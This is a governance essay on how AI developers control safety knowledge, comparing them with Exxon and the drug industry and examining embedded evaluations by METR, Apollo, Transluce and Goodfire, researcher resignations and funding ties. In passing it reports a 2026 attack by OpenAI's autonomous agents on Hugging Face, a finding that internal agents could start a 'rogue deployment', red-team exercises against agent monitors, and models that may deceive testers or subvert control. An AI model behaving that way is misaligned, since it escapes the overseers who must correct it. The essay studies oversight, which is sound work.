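Energy is the clearest precedent for important knowledge inside a company. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate. On average, the forecasts predicted warming of about 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade, close to the actual rate.

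But scientists outside Exxon knew too. Exxon's forecasts were about as good as those of independent academic and government scientists, and its researchers published some of their work in journals. The company could cast doubt on climate science in public, but it could not stop others from measuring the temperature or building their own climate models. Exxon is therefore a precedent for a company that privately knows its product is dangerous, but not for one that is the only party able to find out.

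An AI developer may be closer to that second position. If it finds a danger while testing an unreleased model internally, perhaps no university group could have discovered it independently. But researchers outside the companies can develop most general knowledge about AI, including many of the methods for finding dangers, on models that are already public.

In finance, university economists developed much of the theory of pricing and risk, while banks built their own risk models and held the records of their own loans. Outsiders could still see enough to object, as Raghuram Rajan did when he warned the Federal Reserve in 2005.

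### What the difference changes

The claim that AI knowledge originates in companies is largely true of leading models and of what happens inside the companies, but false of most published research. The contrast with older industries is also weaker than it sounds, since companies discovered most new drugs and Exxon made its own climate forecasts. AI is unusual in how few of its leading products come from outside companies.

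Drug companies in the 1980s needed university cardiologists, but a frontier AI developer can release a model without winning over an established profession. It can hire researchers, have them test the model and publish the results under its own name. Capture would therefore depend less on money given to outside experts than it did in medicine, and more on the developer's power over its own staff.

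Developers still have reasons to court outside researchers, since they recruit from universities and a professor's support may help them with legislators or the public. The joint papers and faculty funding show that these relationships are already common. But a developer can do without any particular professor much more easily than a drug company could do without the people who ran its trials.

The other consequence is that fewer people can contradict a company when it is wrong. Suppose each qualified outsider has a 5 percent chance of checking a doubtful claim and publishing the result. With 100 outsiders, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 percent. With ten, it is about 40 percent. This assumes the outsiders decide independently. If they share the same funder or outlook, even 100 of them may all stay silent.

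Hiring can reduce the number of critics without anyone intending it, because researchers who join a company can no longer check its claims from outside. Universities can help replace those critics by taking on more PhDs, but only if the newcomers can study the company's systems.

Researchers' desire to publish works against secrecy to some extent. Schneier on Security cites evidence that companies can hire researchers for about 20 percent less if they let them publish. A job that pays $200,000 with the right to publish would then have to pay about $250,000 without it. This gives companies a reason to allow some openness, but Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, and a developer with that much to spend can easily afford the higher salaries.

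## Records of what outsiders could examine and repeat

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, but the disputes of 2026 were mostly about unreleased models, training records and the companies' own use of AI, which ordinary users cannot access. Outsiders who do get access may be unable to publish their findings, and other researchers may be unable to repeat their work.

### What each kind of access can answer

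Some safety questions require much deeper access than others:

| What the outsider can examine | A question this can answer |
|---|---|
| Answers from a released model | Will the product on sale help with a cyberattack? |
| An unreleased model, perhaps with fewer safeguards | What could the model do before the company restricted it? |
| The model's raw written reasoning | Did the model recognize that it was in a test? |
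| The model's trained parameters | Does it have abilities that its answers conceal? |
| Training data, rewards and earlier versions | Did training reward deception? |
| Logs of internal use, monitoring systems and staff | Has a model misbehaved inside the company, and did anyone notice? |

Outsiders can have one kind of access without the others. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can study all its parameters but learns nothing about how the developer uses AI internally. An evaluator who interviews a developer's staff may never see the model's parameters.

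Until recently, most outside testers had access to a model only shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such pre-release tests since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why these tests are not enough. A model could do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

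Apollo adds that testing the finished model could not have prevented the 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to examine models during development, so it has an interest in saying this is needed. But a test of the final version cannot show what an earlier version did.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about models that might subvert its control: training did not reward subversion, strong tests find no tendency toward it, no model has attempted it inside the company, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. To check these claims, an outsider needs the training data and rewards for the first, the model itself for the second, logs of internal use for the third,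 and both the raw reasoning and the monitors for the fourth. An evaluator with just one kind of access could write an honest and accurate report that left most of the claims untested.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, frontier developers promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators should therefore see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. They should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it.

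For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR had access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

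Small teams can find a lot with this kind of access. METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which one or two outsiders attacked the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and at OpenAI. The outsiders found new weaknesses at both companies.

In May, METR (2026) also published a critical review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other complaints, METR said that Anthropic had relied on a survey too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic could have ended METR's access in response, but expanded it later that year. This is some evidence against capture, though it comes from a single developer and a well-known evaluator whose exclusion would have attracted attention.

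The deeper access led to a report in November. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

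METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index of model ability, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If so, a company now progressing at twice its old pace would progress at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

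Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, because competitors would like to have figures that reveal how fast a company is improving. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers of the published version cannot tell the difference.

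Anthropic could not hide the redactions, because METR had kept the right to reveal that they existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is more open than some of the drug articles Kasenda and colleagues checked, which did not mention the restrictions in the trial plans. METR's readers know roughly where the gaps are and can be more cautious about the conclusions, though they still cannot repeat the analysis.

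The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording may have been accurate, but it was more reassuring than the private version.

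METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

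OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access, on September 12. Later that month the company published principles for outside assessors, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before anyone published them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as the four groups that would work inside the company. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyzes their internal workings.

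Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which give assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of models saved during training, and conversations with the staff responsible. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will examine its four claims about subversion. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings.

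Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of such a sale could influence an assessor far more than a fee, although Goodfire's refusal counts in its favor.

Transluce published the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a few models, at least one of them internal-only, along with the models' raw reasoning, some of OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI pays for computing but pays Transluce no fee. OpenAI also approves each staff member, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives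 and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, so much of the value of working inside a company comes from access to unreleased ones. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, the board's committee will learn of it, but the public report will not mention it.

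Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

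NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But employees are unlikely to report something worrying if OpenAI has to know about the conversation.

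Transluce takes no fee, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, after its pilot, and may be writing its first report before the terms of that assessment are settled. Transluce could lose that opportunity if the report is harsh. But it will publish which requests OpenAI refused, so OpenAI also has a reason to cooperate.

Apollo criticized OpenAI publicly, even though this could have put its access at risk. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. The disagreement may be partly about timing, because the original plan divided Apollo's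 work into two stages. But if Meinke is right, Apollo can examine only a fraction of the claim about training and has no basis for judging what models have done in internal use.

Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might then be unable to reach a definitive result. An inconclusive report could help OpenAI, which could truthfully say that outsiders had examined its models and found no proof of subversion. Apollo's right to explain its limits offers some protection if people read the explanation as well as the headline.

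*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Longer assessments would make it harder for a company to show assessors only what reflects well on it, but they also increase the risk that assessors come to share the company's outlook, as longer audit assignments do for auditors.

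Government testers also rely on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to enter voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. Because such agreements are voluntary, a developer can withhold its next model from the institutes.

### Reopened drug trials and resident inspectors

Outsiders have sometimes overturned a drug company's findings using the company's own records. In 2001, a medical journal published Study 329, a company-funded trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents. The article described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalyzed the trial and found that paroxetine was no better than a placebo. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, a difference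 that could easily be due to chance. The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behavior among the patients taking paroxetine.

For the reanalysis, Le Noury's team had to read patients' records through a remote connection to the company's system, and needed about 1,000 hours to get through a third of them. The files were available partly because New York's attorney general had sued the company in 2004, and the settlement required it to publish its trial results.

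AI tests should be easier to reanalyze than drug trials. Their records are mostly text, so a second team can read and score them again, and can repeatedly rerun the same test on a saved copy of the model. But the reanalysis of Study 329, a drug trial, came 14 years after the original article. AI companies replace their models so quickly that even a two-year delay would make a correction useless to most customers.

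ALLHAT, a trial of blood pressure drugs, did not depend on the companies' records. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute organized the trial, which ran from 1994 to 2002 and enrolled more than 42,000 patients. It showed that an old, inexpensive diuretic prevented heart attacks as well as newer drugs did, and prevented heart failure better. Public money paid for most of the trial, although Pfizer also contributed and manufacturers supplied drugs. If the manufacturers had refused, the researchers could have bought the drugs from a pharmacy. In AI, an independent team can run a large test of models already on sale, but it cannot buy a model that a developer uses only internally.

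Outsiders cannot build a copy of a nuclear reactor to check it or open a bank's books, but government inspectors can examine both on the public's behalf. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, and government examiners work on site at the largest banks. Their position is much like that of METR or Apollo, with the same risk that they come to share the outlook of the organizations they examine. Unlike AI assessors, though, inspectors have a legal right to be there, so a plant cannot choose who comes or end the visit to avoid difficult questions.

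AI is therefore unusual because outsiders can neither reproduce the most advanced models nor insist on seeing them. Being unable to reproduce the product would not be unusual on its own.

### Whether money is the obstacle

ALLHAT cost more than $100 million, which is a lot for a medical trial but little compared with training a frontier model. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 estimated the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra, from late 2023, at $191 million. Researchers at Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4 times a year. If that rate held for three more years, a run in late 2026 would cost about $2.6 billion ($191 million × 2.4³). Epoch itself forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

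University groups have far less. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed academics and found that they typically had between one and eight advanced chips. Renting eight chips around the clock at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $175,000 a year.

| What the money buys | Date | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ALLHAT, in total | 1994 to 2002 | More than $100 million |
| One frontier training run (extrapolated) | Late 2026 | $2.6 billion |
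| Eight rented chips for a year (assumed price) | 2026 | $175,000 |

On these figures, one training run costs more than the university group would spend on computing in 14,000 years. The same money would pay for roughly 20 trials like ALLHAT.

But an AI evaluator does not have to train a model to test it, just as ALLHAT's researchers did not have to invent the drugs they tested. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of work for one person. Even if each person cost $400,000 a year, the staff time would cost only about $210,000. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could afford many such assessments, but it cannot buy the permission it needs to do them.

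The cleanest way to test whether a certain reward made a model deceptive is to repeat the training without that reward and compare the results. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more than any university or nonprofit could pay, so outsiders must rely on the developer to run the experiment and report it honestly.

### What open-weight models can replace

The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, and they make independent research much easier because researchers don't have to pay to train a model from scratch. Anyone who has downloaded one can study its internal workings, train it further, remove its safeguards and pass an identical copy to another laboratory. The developer cannot redact the results or take back copies that people already have. This weakens two capture channels, access and publication control, for any question that researchers can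 answer with an open-weight model.

Many important questions are of this kind. A researcher can use an open-weight model to test whether a method for detecting deception works, or how easily a criminal could strip out safeguards. Small groups can also study training from the beginning if they keep the model small. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that four advanced chips could train a model with a billion parameters in about 18 days. A model that size may not behave like a frontier model, but it can still show whether some general claims about training are wrong.

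Public computing schemes extend what such groups can do. The United States began a pilot of a national AI research resource in 2024, and Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 advanced chips. At the same assumed price of $2.50 an hour, renting that many chips for a year would cost about $119 million, similar to the cost of the whole ALLHAT trial. Isambard-AI is powerful enough for serious independent science on open-weight models, but the extrapolated frontier run would take it more than 20 years, even if it ran nothing else.

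The importance of a lag of some months depends on the question and the speed of progress. If Anthropic really has fitted two years of progress at the earlier pace into one, a model six months behind lacks what used to be a year's progress. That may hardly matter for a general method of testing. But if a danger first appears in the most capable models, the developer can know about it for months before outsiders can look for it.

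Outsiders cannot answer other questions, however small the lag becomes, because those questions concern a particular company. Outsiders cannot use an open-weight model to learn whether another developer's unreleased model deceives its testers or what that model's training rewarded. Nor can they use it to learn whether AI agents have misbehaved inside the company, whether staff acted on the warnings, or how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Public computing does not help either, because outsiders lack the company's records.

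The convenience of open-weight models could also skew what independent researchers study. A university group can study these models without a developer's approval and publish whatever it finds, but a group that asks to study a company's internal use of AI may wait months and then be refused. If most groups sensibly choose open-weight models, independent research will be strong on how AI models work in general, but companies will remain the main source of information about their own conduct.

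## Surveys and case reports on researchers committed to reducing risk

If companies are the main source of information about their own conduct, it matters whether employees will tell outsiders what the company would rather keep quiet. An employee who took the job to prevent a disaster might do so. The experiments on payment did not involve such people, so the evidence about them comes from a few surveys, an open letter, and the accounts of those who resigned, lost their jobs or stayed.

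### How common the commitment is

Evidence on this is limited. Surveys of the field mostly cover researchers' views on AI, not why they took their jobs or what they would give up. *Studying People to Study AI* covered 93 safety and ethics researchers in 2026, but about 71 percent of them worked in universities, and the questions were about research methods. Only one of its 17 interviewees worked in industry.

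*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a better-known survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2022. The typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Asked about such an outcome resulting specifically from humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical researcher gave 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, and the mismatch shows how rough such estimates are. Only about 17 percent of the roughly 4,300 researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and the most worried may have been the most likely to reply.

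People can also believe in a risk without being committed to reducing it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could stop work together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Respondents could agree without giving anything up or specifying how dangerous a capability would have to be.

An open letter from July 2026 gives some idea of how many of AI developers' own staff are committed to reducing risk. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. A copy of the list from July 28, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google is far larger than Anthropic, so the concern is either more common at Anthropic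 or easier to express there.

The letter is weak evidence that the signers would defy their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, so many employees were agreeing with their bosses. The list includes recruiters and sales staff as well as safety researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down now. Still, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously, which suggests that some expected trouble.

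A signature is also a poor predictor of what a person will do next. By early October, one signer, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, and OpenAI had dismissed another, Jasmine Wang. A third, Evan Hubinger, had stayed at Anthropic and said publicly that AI might well kill everyone.

### Resignations, dismissals and a warning from inside

Coxon had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Coxon considered the companies' safety work too weak for the competitive pressure on it, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher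 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had criticized OpenAI too, so his warning was unlikely to raise their value. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that he feared what the race would lead it to do later. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but not evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. It is also not a case of a safety researcher resisting capture, because his job was to make models more capable.

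Nolan quotes no reply from Anthropic as a company, but two of its senior safety researchers responded in their own names. Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered current risks low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

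A company that controlled everything its scientists said would not have let Hubinger publish that. But he was not really contradicting his employer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article on the money behind AI safety groups, reports that Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. Hubinger also published an opinion, which a company can tolerate much more easily than the release of test results it wants to withhold.

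David Robinson criticized his employer more directly. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

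OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may be true and still not answer Robinson, since a company can improve its safeguards every year and still fall behind the risks. His case also shows a limit of safety reports, because readers of those 12 reports could not have known what the person in charge of them would later say about the company's culture.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI first said that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' own account, which they gave in a letter to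 OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said that its work required a high degree of trust.

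OpenAI has not said what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July. He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thought the type of information mattered a great deal in judging a step as drastic as dismissal. Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could discourage others, because employees who have to brief outside evaluators now know they could be fired for a mistake but don't know what would count as one.

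People who left OpenAI before mid-2024 had even more to lose by speaking. The company asked departing staff to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After press reports in May, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. It also released former employees from the promise, unless it bound both sides. Former staff can now call the company's culture broken, as Robinson did, but confidentiality agreements still bar them from publishing its internal test results.

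### How commitment could protect researchers

Coxon and Kokotajlo were both prepared to lose a lot of money, which is hard to explain unless they meant what they said. Most people who resign over safety probably give up less. Axios points out that others left after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. 凤凰网 quotes an online commenter who wants everyone who resigns for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold.

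A large shareholding doesn't prove that a researcher is insincere. Suppose a researcher has $5 million in vested shares and would earn another $2 million a year by staying. If public criticism lowered the company's value by 0.1 percent, the researcher would lose $5,000. Resigning would cost $2 million in the first year alone, 400 times as much. A resignation is therefore better evidence of commitment than criticism, even when the person who resigns is already rich.

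Committed researchers also have friends and possible employers elsewhere. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). He soon joined Anthropic. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees publicly supported Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the work that Anthropic had turned down. These employees sided with a rival against their own companies' commercial interest, so they had not simply adopted their employers' views.

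These networks may protect researchers from dependence on one company, but they offer less protection from an outlook that all the companies share. Leike left one frontier developer and joined another, and the letter on military use didn't stop OpenAI from making its own deal with the Pentagon.

### How it could make capture easier

The belief that Coxon described at Anthropic could keep a sincere person in the job through almost anything. On this view, somebody will build extremely powerful AI whatever any one company does, and the world will probably be safer if the most careful company builds it first. To do that, the company needs money, customers and fast releases. Anyone who accepts this has a safety reason to support whatever helps the company compete, and to hesitate before publishing anything that would slow it down.

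The argument may be right. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company leads and 20 percent if a careless one does, and each is equally likely to lead. The overall risk is 15 percent. If good researchers join the careful company and raise its chance of leading to 70 percent, the risk falls to 13 percent. But suppose their work also speeds up the race, so that both companies skip some tests and the risk rises by 3 points whichever one leads. The overall risk is then 16 percent, which is higher than if the researchers had not joined.

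Nobody can measure that last effect well, and people who work for the careful company have a strong incentive to think it is small. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

Many of the same people have asked for a way out of the race, though, which we wouldn't expect if they only wanted their own company to win. The July letter said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that even Sam Altman said after the Hugging Face attack that the industry might have to pace itself. But a company gives up little by calling for a joint slowdown while its rivals haven't agreed to one.

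Money makes the problem worse because, at an AI developer, financial interest and duty can favor the same actions, whereas in most conflicts of interest they favor different ones. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was aiming to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, an employee with a thousandth of one percent of the company would own shares worth $20 million. An employee who also believes that Anthropic should lead for everyone's sake may never face a decision that shows which motive is stronger. Owning shares might also encourage caution, because a serious accident would lower their price, but only if the accident happened before the employee sold them.

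The people most likely to object are also the most likely to leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on long-term risks of AI had left. He described a "chilling effect" on research about those risks, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over decisions about what was appropriate to publish. He could not speak for everyone who had left, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

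A company can lose whole teams when their leaders resign. OpenAI disbanded Leike's team the month he left, and another in October 2024 after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had responded to Leike by saying that it isn't easy to make a new technology safe for the first time, as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They were right, but that difficulty is also a reason to keep such teams.

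On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. If they all left together, the companies would lose scarce skills and a good deal of credibility, but the companies could replace people who left one at a time with others who worry less about safety. People who check what a company's own AI agents have been doing can't easily continue that work from outside, so it may be better for them to stay and demand changes, as long as they decide in advance what would make them leave.

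### Donations from founders and staff

Committed people may also give away the money they make from AI, and some of it will probably go to groups that check AI companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had promised to match their donations. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the founders' pledge could be worth $37.8 billion, based on reported ownership stakes that the company has not confirmed. The founders have not named any recipients, but a tenth of that sum, given to AI safety over 20 years, would come to about $190 million a year.

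Safety nonprofits already depend on very few donors. According to the article, roughly 30 to 40 percent of traceable funding comes through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The article's dollar figures are less reliable. It gives $336 million as both Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding since 2017 and its total funding for all causes since 2011. It then describes the founders' pledge as about seven times that amount, although its own estimate of the pledge is more than 100 times that amount.

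Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests safety methods, is one example of this dependence. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The timing of grants may explain the drop, because US nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. But the income of a group with many donors would not fall this close to zero.

Some of the donors and grantmakers also have close ties to the companies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. The article found no evidence that this had influenced any grants. Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that scores AI companies on safety. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board, and Anthropic consistently scores highest. But SaferAI has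 repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

These donors are less likely than drug companies to press for particular findings. A drug company that sponsors a trial can choose which drugs to compare, and it makes money if its own drug does well. A founder who gives through an independent foundation usually has no such control over a study and may want to hear bad news.

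But a grantmaker who funds whatever research seems most valuable can still influence a field by leaving other approaches without money, much as drug companies did in the heart-drug case. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organization, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder" to convince, and that the field produced too little of the work it most needed. Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, so he is not neutral, but rejected applicants are well placed to notice what doesn't get funded.

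A promise to give the money away doesn't remove the donor's interest in the company's success either. A founder who plans to donate 80 percent of a fortune gains less personally when the share price rises, but the causes the founder cares about stand to receive more. Nonprofits hoping for some of the money also have a reason to want the company to do well. Donors could reduce this problem by selling their shares before making grants and letting people with no ties to the company choose the recipients. METR has gone further by seeking money outside the usual network, from donors such as the Pew Charitable Trusts.

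### Doctors were committed too

Doctors are a useful comparison because nearly all of them want their patients to get better. The cardiologists in the heart-drug case wanted this too, but their good intentions did not protect their patients.

A 2001 survey by Michael Steinman and colleagues suggests how people committed to reducing risk come to accept favors from industry. They asked 117 trainee doctors at a university hospital about their dealings with drug companies, and 105 replied. Of these, 61 percent said that the companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent believed the same of other doctors. The thirteen trainees who thought it was wrong to accept lunches from drug companies at conferences had all done so.

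AI safety researchers are more suspicious of a new model than those doctors, who hope that a new drug will work. They expect that the model may be dangerous, so a developer should find it harder to persuade them that its product is harmless. The developer may find it much easier to persuade its own safety researchers that it is more careful than its rivals, since most of them would like to believe it. That belief is also harder to test than a belief about a drug, because nobody can repeat the race to build AI with a different company in the lead.

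### Changes of mind that nobody announces

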